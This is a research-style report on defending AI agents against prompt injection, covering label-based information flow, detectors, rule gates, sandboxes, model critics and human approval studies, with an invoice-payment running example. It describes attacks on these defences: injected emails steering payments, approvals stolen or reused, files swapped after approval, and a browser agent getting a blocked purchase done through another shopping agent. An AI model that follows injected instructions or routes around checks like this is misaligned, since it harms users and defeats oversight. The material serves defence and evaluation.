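Text can still be unsafe after it has gone through a filter. An injection can influence what a model puts in a summary, as seems to have happened often in Cheng and Tsao's email assistant. Text rewritten by a sanitiser has the same weakness. An email that passes a detector still comes from the same, possibly untrusted, sender.

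A person's review can justify trusting only the text they saw, and only for the use they approved. A clerk who confirms that an invoice is genuine hasn't agreed that the acting agent may follow instructions in it. The clerk also has to see everything the model will see, including text that an email program would normally hide.

Fixed code can extract a value without a model. If a program reads the total from a set field of an electronic invoice, no wording elsewhere in the email can change what the program does. This establishes where the total came from and what form it has, but not that it is true, because the supplier chose it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* notes that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. That would stop someone from forging the supplier's address, but an email sent from the supplier's hijacked mailbox would still pass.

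A firm can also accept material only from a vetted source, such as the supplier records, and trust that material for as long as the firm controls who can change the source. Kim and colleagues' system lets users mark a source as trusted once, always or never. If the clerk had chosen "always" for the paper supplier's mailbox in the spring, the system would still have trusted the mailbox after the outsider broke in.

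### How labels combine

Labels store these judgements so that software can apply them later. In Fides, each value has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. When the system combines values, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and the people who may read it are those who may read every input.

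Suppose the accounts assistant compares the paper supplier's invoice with the firm's record of that supplier:

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's record | Trusted | Clerk and manager |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Clerk and supplier |
| Comparison of the two | Untrusted | Clerk |

It is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer. Fides therefore gives anything a model writes the combined label of everything in its context.

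As in CaMeL, software checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. Under one basic policy, a consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Under another, a call may send information only to people on that information's list of readers.

If an accounts assistant isn't split into separate agents, any payment it proposes after reading the email is untrusted. The software therefore blocks the payment, even when the invoice is genuine and the account number was copied from the firm's own records. The assistant also can't send its comparison to the manager, because the manager isn't on the email's list of readers.

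Combining labels can tighten these restrictions but never loosen them, so they build up. After the assistant reads one email, it can't pay any supplier for the rest of the session, including suppliers whose emails it hasn't opened.

Fides hides a tool result in an opaque variable only when showing the result would make the label on the acting agent's context stricter. The agent can still see a trusted date while the untrusted message next to it stays hidden. If it needs anything from the message, it relies on a quarantined model, as in the dual model pattern. Policies can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

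Another approach, which Fides doesn't use, is to work out which messages influenced an answer and have the model generate the answer again from only those messages. The new answer then needs only those messages' labels.

### What the labels cost in Fides

Fides's developers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against Fides with its policies switched off. With the policies switched on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude cases that the developers judged AgentDojo had misclassified. Some of those cases were attacks that only altered text, such as a summary, which the policies don't try to prevent.

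The next table shows task completion without attacks.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables that the agent can't query, with policies | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| Fides with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent made it nearly useless for Slack tasks. Fides recovered some of the loss. On average, it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with policies, and 16 more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. Fides did worse only on travel tasks. The policies there allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted material, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, while Fides completed fewer tasks because GPT-4o had difficulty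 using variables.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* attributes most of the failures to the policies working as intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. The model caused other failures. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the ones it needed, which needlessly made its context untrusted.

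The researchers also knew which fields AgentDojo's attacks used, and marked those fields as untrusted. A firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to mark more of them and would probably see more refusals.

Correct labels don't ensure a sensible decision. In another task, the user wanted the password changed if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts, which counted as trusted, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It changed the password because one amount was large, without checking that transaction's description, and this broke no policy.

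### Asking instead of refusing

Prompt Flow Integrity often asks the user in cases where Fides would refuse. Like Fides, it hides untrusted results in opaque variables and has a reading agent answer questions about them. The software records the source of each result and labels each of the reading agent's answers with the sources of everything that agent has read. The makers of each tool can mark its results as trusted, untrusted or "transparent". A transparent tool, such as a currency converter, gives its results the same label as its input.

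The user gets an alert before untrusted data enters a privileged tool call or the final answer, and before the acting agent follows untrusted text as an instruction. The alert shows the data, its sources and where it will go. In the accounts assistant, each payment whose amount comes from an email would trigger an alert.

In one comparison on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed 81.4% of tasks, but only 12.4% were both completed and safe from every attack in the test. Prompt Flow Integrity raised the second figure to 61.9%, and its rate of successful attacks was zero. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful once the user had received a warning, because the user might refuse. The zero therefore means that no attack got through without a warning, and it doesn't measure how many attacks a tired user would approve despite the warning.

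The system raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Its developers report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is harmless, such as a legitimate invoice.

Tasks took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Tasks on a second benchmark, of operating-system commands, took about three times as long. The researchers examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and theirs failed. In about three quarters of them, the acting agent misused the opaque variables or asked the reading agent a badly formed question. Better models or training might prevent many of these failures.

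*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that avoids the work of labelling every value by labelling whole agents, tools and databases. SEAgent records the path that information takes between them, then follows policies to allow the path, block it or ask the user. In its developers' tests, it stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, with few false alarms in most settings. Its labels are easier to set up but less precise, since one label on the mailbox tool covers both an invoice total and the outsider's sentence.

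### Why keep a filter that attackers can beat

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including four detectors, and found that attackers who adapt to a defence could bypass all of them, with success rates above 90% against most. A detector therefore shouldn't be the only safeguard between an email and a payment tool. Relying on a detector is less of a concern when it protects a reading agent that can't pay anyone.

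Detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, so Nasr and colleagues still call them useful, though limited. They can also help keep an agent on the user's task, which, as *SPILLWAY* points out, it may abandon after reading an injection. If the outsider's sentence takes over the reading agent, later checks may save the £4,200, but the firm's honest suppliers could still go unpaid that week. Removing the sentence before the agent reads it avoids this. A flagged email can also prompt the clerk to phone the paper supplier, who may not know that anyone has broken into the mailbox.

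False alarms are the main drawback, and the firm can limit their effect by sending flagged emails to the clerk instead of deleting them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the clerk would receive about ten harmless emails a month. The firm shouldn't relax any other control when the detector finds nothing, and an email that passes should keep its untrusted label.

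## Checking a proposed action before it runs

A payment can go wrong even if nobody has tampered with any email. Suppose the accounts assistant pays the paper supplier's genuine invoice, but the bank's reply gets lost. The acting agent sees an error, tries again and pays £4,200 twice. No filter could have prevented this, because nothing was wrong with the email. Jing (2026) similarly notes in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that an agent running commands on a computer may delete a protected file or reuse an old approval even when its goal is legitimate and its inputs are trustworthy.

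A proposed action needs its own check just before it runs. Either ordinary software checks it against a set of rules, or a second model judges it.

### Telling the agent to ask first

Jing tested a simpler safeguard, which was to instruct the agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) received this instruction, and each decided 150 cases five times. Overall, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

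This figure makes the models look worse than they were, because a request for approval counts as permission in Jing's main results, on the assumption that an agent working alone might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused outright, but it asked for approval in about a third of its decisions. If a person had answered those requests, some of the operations would not have run.

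The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse, because a firm can't rely on a safeguard that may produce different decisions for the same request. Each model decided each case five times, at the setting that makes its output least random. All five decisions agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

### One payment, step by step

A rule-based check gives the same answer every time. In the accounts assistant, it might handle the £4,200 payment like this:

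1. The acting agent fills in a typed request with the operation ("pay invoice"), the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. The orchestrator adds the account number from the supplier's record.
2. The check looks up the rules for that operation. If there are none, it refuses the request.
3. The check compares the request with each rule and returns the strictest verdict, which is to allow, refuse or escalate.
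4. If the verdict is "allow", the orchestrator confirms that the request hasn't changed since the check and makes the payment.
5. The software records the request, the verdict, the rule that decided it and the bank's reply.

The firm's rules for payments could be short:

| Rule | If the request breaks it |
|---|---|
| The account number matches the supplier's record | Refuse |
| The firm has not already paid this invoice number | Refuse |
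| The amount matches an open order | Escalate to the clerk |
| This week's payments total less than £20,000 | Escalate to the clerk |

The second rule stops the double payment, but only if the software marks the invoice as paid when it sends the payment. If it waited for the bank's reply, the lost reply would leave the invoice marked as unpaid. The check can also read values, such as the invoice number, that the acting agent handles only as opaque variables.

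The weekly limit is there because checking calls one at a time can miss a harmful series of calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes a check that keeps a running budget for each task and ties every action to an unfinished part of the task. Once an agent has paid the paper supplier, a second payment would no longer match any unfinished part.

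Rules can also use the labels that software attached earlier to check where a value came from. The banking policy in *AgentCap* (2026) permits a payment that the user requested but rejects a recipient whose details came from a document. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a way to prepare such rules for each task. A separate model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no untrusted material, and decides how the agent may obtain each argument. It can fix the value in advance, require the agent to take it from a named field of a particular tool's result, or let the agent choose it if the argument doesn't matter for security.

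### What Jing's checks prevented

Jing measured how much protection a check like this gives an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher. The system has four roles:

- a planner, which drafts actions
- a policy gate, which allows, refuses or escalates them
- an executor, which confirms the permission and runs the action
- an auditor, which reviews the records for unresolved items

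The gate applies 17 rules to written commands and typed requests. If it escalates an action and nobody answers in time, it refuses the action. The agent can't alter the gate, the rules or the records.

Of the benchmark's 313 cases, 54 are legitimate tasks, 74 are openly dangerous operations, and 122 are attempts to disguise a forbidden command. Another 31 tamper with an action after approval or misuse an old permission. The remaining 32 break part of the system, for instance by removing the rules file, to test whether the system then refuses to act.

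Jing compared eight versions of the system. The main attack figures come from 117 of the disguised commands, because the other five could not have run on any version. This table leaves out three versions that aren't directly comparable or that Jing kept mainly for reference.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
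| Full gate, with typed requests and records | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a last check that the file hasn't changed | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is a restriction that the operating system places on a running program, such as allowing it to write only in one folder. It accounts for all of the final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. A rule that inspects a command's text has to match every way of writing that command, and there are many. The sandbox applies however the command is written, because it acts when the program tries to change a file.

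The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing used a model of the sandbox's behaviour instead of running every case in the real one. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that tested it properly, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The two percentages agree only by chance, since the five attacks the model predicted would succeed were all different from the five that did. Three of the five successful attacks deleted files in the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and stray files made the result of another unclear. The fifth was a real escape, in which the agent deleted a file on a different drive and the sandbox raised no error.

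A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and off. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran when it was off, and no attack ran only when it was on.

The sandbox also caused the refusals. The gate refused no legitimate task, but its rules allowed the agent to write in a temporary folder that the sandbox had closed. The 11.1% is 6 of 54 tasks, and a firm could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders. Jing first counted 11 tasks, but 5 of those only read files, and the real sandbox would have allowed them.

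The low attack rate applies only to disguised commands. Jing also reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the complete system. This figure counts escalated actions as allowed too, so a careful person reviewing them could reduce it, but the 17 rules didn't cover every dangerous operation.

One person wrote both the rules and the attacks and tested them on one computer, so another firm shouldn't expect the same percentages. The sandbox's contribution is a more useful finding, because it suggests adding a second layer that doesn't depend on reading the request correctly. A sandbox on the firm's computer can't check a payment, because the bank carries it out elsewhere. For the accounts assistant, the nearest equivalent would be a limit that the bank enforces, such as an account that can pay only listed suppliers.

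By running attacks, Jing also found faults in the system's own software that reviewing the design had not revealed. One fault caused an error that the system treated as a refusal, so the system looked stricter when part of it had stopped working. Another made the log lose entries when several processes wrote to it at once; with eight processes, it lost 31.32% of them. Making the processes take turns fixed this, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

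### Permission for one exact action

Checking an action doesn't help if someone can change it after it is approved but before it runs. In an early version of Jing's system, the gate recorded what an agent said it would do but not the contents of the file it would run. An agent could get permission to run a harmless file, replace its contents and run the new version. In a live test, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file.

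The remedy is to tie the permission to the exact bytes that will run. When the gate allows an action, it computes a fingerprint of those bytes, which changes if any byte changes. The executor recomputes the fingerprint just before it runs the file and stops if the two don't match. Adding this check raised the share of blocked tampering cases from 61.3% to 90.3%, and none of the seven live attempts worked after the fix.

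A permission also has to expire once the agent has used it. Otherwise, permission to pay £4,200 on Friday would cover the same payment again on Monday. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse a permission, and making each permission valid for one use raised this to 100%. The executor itself records each use, so a failure elsewhere can't make an old permission valid again.

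*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that also puts each action into a standard form before checking it, because "£4200" and "£4,200.00" are the same payment but would otherwise have different fingerprints. The gate uses up the permission before the action runs. If it did so afterwards, a crash between the two steps could leave the firm with a completed payment and a permission to make it again.

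Even an action that exactly matches its approval can do more than the approver expected. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, a programming agent. The agent had permission to run one exact command, which saves a set of changes to a project. The project contained a script that ran automatically with that command and added other changed files. In 9 of 20 runs, the approved command saved a change that the approval didn't cover, with no attacker involved.

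Wang also built a permission token tied to details such as the agent, the session and the command. The token stopped one agent from using another's permission but made almost no difference to the problem with the script, because the command had not changed. Wang planted the script, so the 45% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects. The accounts firm still needs to find out what else its payment tool does, such as adding the payee to a list of trusted accounts.

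### Rules that change during a task

A fixed set of rules suits the accounts assistant because it does the same job every week. A general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and may not know which ones until it has started. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates its rules as the task proceeds.

A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive. A program called an SMT solver can prove whether the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed. If they do, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it.

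Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do what Alice's to-do email says.

1. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. This requires three more tools, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow automatically so that it can post only to that name.
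4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the drafting model falls for it and proposes adding the email tool, the solver identifies this as an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents were about as useful with Progent as without it. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

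The approver's decision is still difficult. In the example, the legitimate and malicious requests for more tools both arrive in emails, and the solver can't tell which the user would want. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool result contains an attack. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver refuses the bad changes. Progent also has a setting that approves every expansion automatically. The same paper notes that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack that makes the agent give the user a false answer.

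Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, shows how much a check's protection depends on its rules. In a live test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Uchibeke's company sells this kind of check, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it makes sense that a check gives little protection if its rules allow what the attacker wants.

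### Chrome's second model

Rules are hard to write for an agent that clicks through websites, so Google added a second model to the checks in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported that the agent, called auto browse, launched the following month for paying US subscribers.

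The main model, Gemini, reads web pages and proposes each action, so a malicious page can mislead it. A separate model built with Gemini, called the User Alignment Critic, then judges whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives information about the proposed action but not the page's raw content. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the agent proposes adding one to the basket, the critic should approve. If the critic vetoes an action, it gives the main model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

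Parker says this design prevents web content from poisoning the critic "directly", but an indirect route may remain. In its guidance for developers of browser agents, Google (2026) says critics compare the user's request with a tool's name and arguments. The main model writes those arguments after reading the page, so a hijacked model could try to include text that persuades the critic. Limiting the arguments to short, typed values would make this harder, as it does in a handoff.

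Chrome's design also limits which sites the agent can use. It keeps two lists of origins (an origin is, roughly, one website) for each session:

- The agent may read sites on the read-only list.
- It may read, click and type on sites on the read-writable list.

If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go on the first list and the grocer's site on the second. If the recipe page carried an advertisement from a third site, the agent would not see it. The agent also could not send anything to that site, because only sites on the second list can receive information.

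A component that doesn't see untrusted web content decides which sites the task needs. Before the agent opens a new site, a version of the critic checks that the site is relevant. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public address, which makes it harder to hide private data in one. The browser can reliably enforce the lists of sites, but what goes on them depends partly on a model's judgement. The agent also tries to get the user's confirmation before purchases and other sensitive steps.

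Parker acknowledged that the first version was simpler and tracked only the read-writable list. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the critic, the site limits and human approval as the core of the design. It mentions a limit to sites relevant to the task but not a separate read-only list. It also describes newer controls that let companies apply their rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes another addition, an artificial web of thousands of simulated sites where engineers test auto browse against injections.

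Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a success rate for attacks, so it is hard to know how well the critic works. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), an independent study of seven browsers early in 2026, gives some reason for caution. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content. In Chrome with Gemini, the researchers found the conditions that would let a malicious site use the agent to get around this restriction if an injection succeeded. They carried out the full attack only on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

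In August, researchers from the security company Zenity showed that they had made Gemini in Chrome delete servers rented from Amazon, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. A critic is supposed to veto this kind of action, so the critic either approved the deletion or never received it. Google fixed all the flaws Zenity reported.

### Choosing between rules and a critic

A critic can judge an action that nobody thought to write a rule for, and it may recognise a dangerous command in an unfamiliar form. But it may misjudge an action that a rule would have caught. Jing notes that wording that sounds like authorisation can persuade a model but has no effect on fixed rules. If the rules refuse anything unlisted, a gap in them usually makes a legitimate task fail, which is inconvenient but safer than letting an unknown action through.

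Rules are also more predictable and cheaper. The same request always gets the same verdict, and a firm can find out which rule produced it. Jing's gate used no model tokens, whereas the three models cost an average of $0.22 per attempted decision. Google's developer guidance classes critics as probabilistic safeguards, which can reduce the number of successful attacks but can't guarantee that they will stop any particular one. Bhattarai and Vu argue that this is especially true of a critic that reads the same mixture of instructions and untrusted text as the agent. Keeping page content away from the critic, as Chrome does, removes the most obvious weakness it shares with the agent. But Chrome's critic and main model both use Gemini, so they may still make some of the same mistakes.

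Neither kind of check works if the agent can get another agent to take the action unchecked. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a test in which OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing an Amazon purchase. The Zenity researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. A check on purchases therefore also needs to cover requests for another agent to buy something.

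Both kinds of check can also miss small harms within the permitted range. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a web standards meeting, records this objection. A price limit won't stop a site from steering an agent towards a slightly overpriced product, and a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on every copy. Another participant replied that fixed limits could form an "outer envelope" that removes most of the danger, with models judging the actions inside it. This participant also considered an overpriced sweater a less serious problem than a shop that can read the user's email.

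Combining the rules and the critic this way seems sensible, as long as the critic can refuse or escalate an action but can't overturn a refusal by the rules. A browser agent needs the critic because its rules can't anticipate every page. The accounts assistant would gain much less from one. If the critic saw only the clerk's request and a proposed payment of £4,200 to a known supplier, it would have little reason to object, whereas a rule can compare the amount with the order.

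## Asking a person to approve

When an action check escalates a payment, a person has to decide whether to allow it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that agents ask for confirmation before sensitive actions wherever possible, but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. The protection depends on what the person is approving, what the request tells them, and how many requests they have already answered that day.

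### What to approve, when and by whom

A firm can ask someone to approve a plan, a tool, an exact action or a finished batch of work.

| The person approves | In the accounts assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | "Fetch the mail, pay each invoice, email the manager" | False details can fill in the steps later |
| A tool | "The assistant may use the payment tool" | The agent can use the tool with any details |
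| An exact action | "Pay £4,200.00 to this account for this invoice" | The person may stop reading after many requests |
| A finished batch | All the week's payments, prepared but not yet sent | A bad payment can go unnoticed among many good ones |

A person can also review an agent's actions after they take effect. This avoids delays, but it helps only if the person can undo mistakes. It would suit an assistant that files emails into folders, but not one that makes payments, because a thief may have moved the £4,200 by the time the clerk reads Friday's report on Monday.

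With batch approval, the agent does all the preparation first, but nothing takes effect until someone agrees. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a system that does this for files. The agent's changes go into a staging area, and a person reviews them together before they become permanent.

The user is usually the approver, because they know what they asked for. But a user who wants the job finished may agree too quickly, and a dishonest clerk could approve a payment to a friend. For large payments, the firm could also require the manager's approval, like the two-key locks that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The orchestrator should send the manager the request, because an outsider may have influenced any email the assistant writes. A second approver adds delay and may know too little about the order to notice a mistake.

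### Approving a tool or an exact call

Dongol uses an email assistant to show how much the scope of an approval matters. In each round, the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. The assistant's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

In the version called Tool Approval, Alice's approval allows the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker emails an instruction to send the private data, and the model follows it just after Alice has approved her reply:

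1. The monitor finds an unused approval for the sending tool, so it allows the injected call.
2. The attacker receives the private data.
3. The plan tries to send Alice's reply. The injected call has used up her approval, so the monitor refuses.

Each approval is valid only once, but this doesn't help, because the injected call gets there first.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact reply, and the monitor refuses any message that differs from it. The injected call fails unless the private data is identical to her reply, in which case the attacker receives only the text she approved. Dongol proves that this version meets the standard of relative security against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages.

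An attacker who can also time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the reply. If it does, the injected call succeeds and the message goes out one step early. Otherwise, the message goes out when planned. This rarely matters, though it could if the attacker could get Alice to reply with guesses at a short secret such as a PIN. Sending approved replies only at fixed times should hide the difference in timing.

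If a clerk using the accounts assistant approved only "a payment", the approval would cover whatever payment the acting agent proposed next. The approval should name the amount, the account and the invoice.

### What the request should show

An exact description of an action may still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name look right, but someone who sees only this request can't tell what the file contains.

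The researchers designed a screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and describes its effect, given the earlier steps. In the example, it would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind this description, and the software marks any missing evidence.

A study of 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen, compared this screen with simpler ones. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

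| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

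Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether stating the effect helped further is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Reviewers at work would probably do worse, because they rarely see harmful requests and have little reason to expect them.

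For a coding agent, the effect of a command may depend on files that don't appear in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes old build files in one project but source code in another, because the two projects define "clean" differently. Their system, Caper, runs the command in a sandboxed copy of the project and reports what changed. A model then approves or rejects the result, though a person could use the same report. On 102 tasks with hidden harm, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

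No one can try out a bank payment this way, because reversing the change on the firm's computer wouldn't bring the money back. The request has to describe the payment's effect instead. Suppose an outsider who controls the paper supplier's mailbox changes the £4,200 invoice to £10,000. The action check escalates the payment because it doesn't match the order, and the clerk might see this:

| What the clerk sees | Where the software gets it |
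|---|---|
| Pay £10,000.00 to the paper supplier, account ending 3391 | The exact call that will run |
| You asked: "Pay the invoices that arrived this week" | The clerk's request, word for word |
| The account number is the one on file, which staff confirmed by phone in March | The supplier's record |
| The amount comes from an email received on Friday. The open order is for £4,200.00 | The label on the amount, and the list of orders |
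| You can cancel until 5 p.m. After that, the supplier would have to return the money | The firm's payment settings |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. A clerk may reasonably spend ten seconds reviewing a payment they can cancel that afternoon and several minutes on one they can't.

The agent under review shouldn't write any of the text in the approval request, because a mistaken or hijacked agent can give persuasive reasons for a bad action. For this reason, the automatic approver described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* never sees the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tried including them, along with the results of the agent's tool calls, the approver did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The approver in that test was a model, but people can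 also be persuaded. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends including the agent's reasoning so that reviewers can decide quickly, but it seems best to leave it out of the request and let a clerk who wants it look it up in the log.

### How well people judge plans and steps

Approving one plan is quicker than approving twenty actions, but people often trust plans they shouldn't. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

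Three of the tasks came with flawed plans. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of people said they didn't trust those plans to produce a correct result. Editing also lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. It did help with a currency exchange, where the plan had put two transactions into one step, raising the assistant's success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%.

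Having people approve each step clearly improved results in only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and letting people correct it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that made many mistakes. Newer models make better plans, but people who rarely see a bad plan may become less likely to look for one.

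Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The difference suggests that users read plans more carefully, though many rejections may come from programmers who want the job done differently. These figures don't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

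The timing of checks also affects how long a task takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that made planted mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person checked the work at a few points along the way in some tasks and only at the end in others. Checking along the way reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of people preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and almost none when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late.

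Early checks saved time in the study because each mistake spoiled the steps after it. The study measured time and preference, not resistance to attacks. In the accounts assistant, one wrong invoice doesn't affect the next, so the clerk can safely wait and review the prepared payments together. An early check would be more useful in a long programming task, where later work builds on earlier choices.

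### Why people stop reading

Programmers who use coding agents may see dozens of permission requests a day, and they approve nearly all of them. For Claude Code, Anthropic has published approval rates of 93% and, in August 2026, 97%. High rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But Anthropic also reports that users pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

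Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them by having a research company plant one clearly dangerous command in the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own work was at risk.

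Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check carefully. The sample wasn't representative, and the figures depend on what people remembered and chose to report.

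Some people stop approving individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

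None of this is specific to language models. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites 2012 research in which few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software. It also cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept familiar-looking consent notices without much thought. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as the accounts clerk usually is.

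Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure, so it is risky to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. For example, software shouldn't stop asking a clerk to approve payments just because the clerk has approved 40 in a row.

A better way to reduce the number of requests is to limit what an action can affect. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as a way to make Claude Code safer and more autonomous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut permission requests by 84%. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, and the approach fails if someone misconfigures the sandbox.

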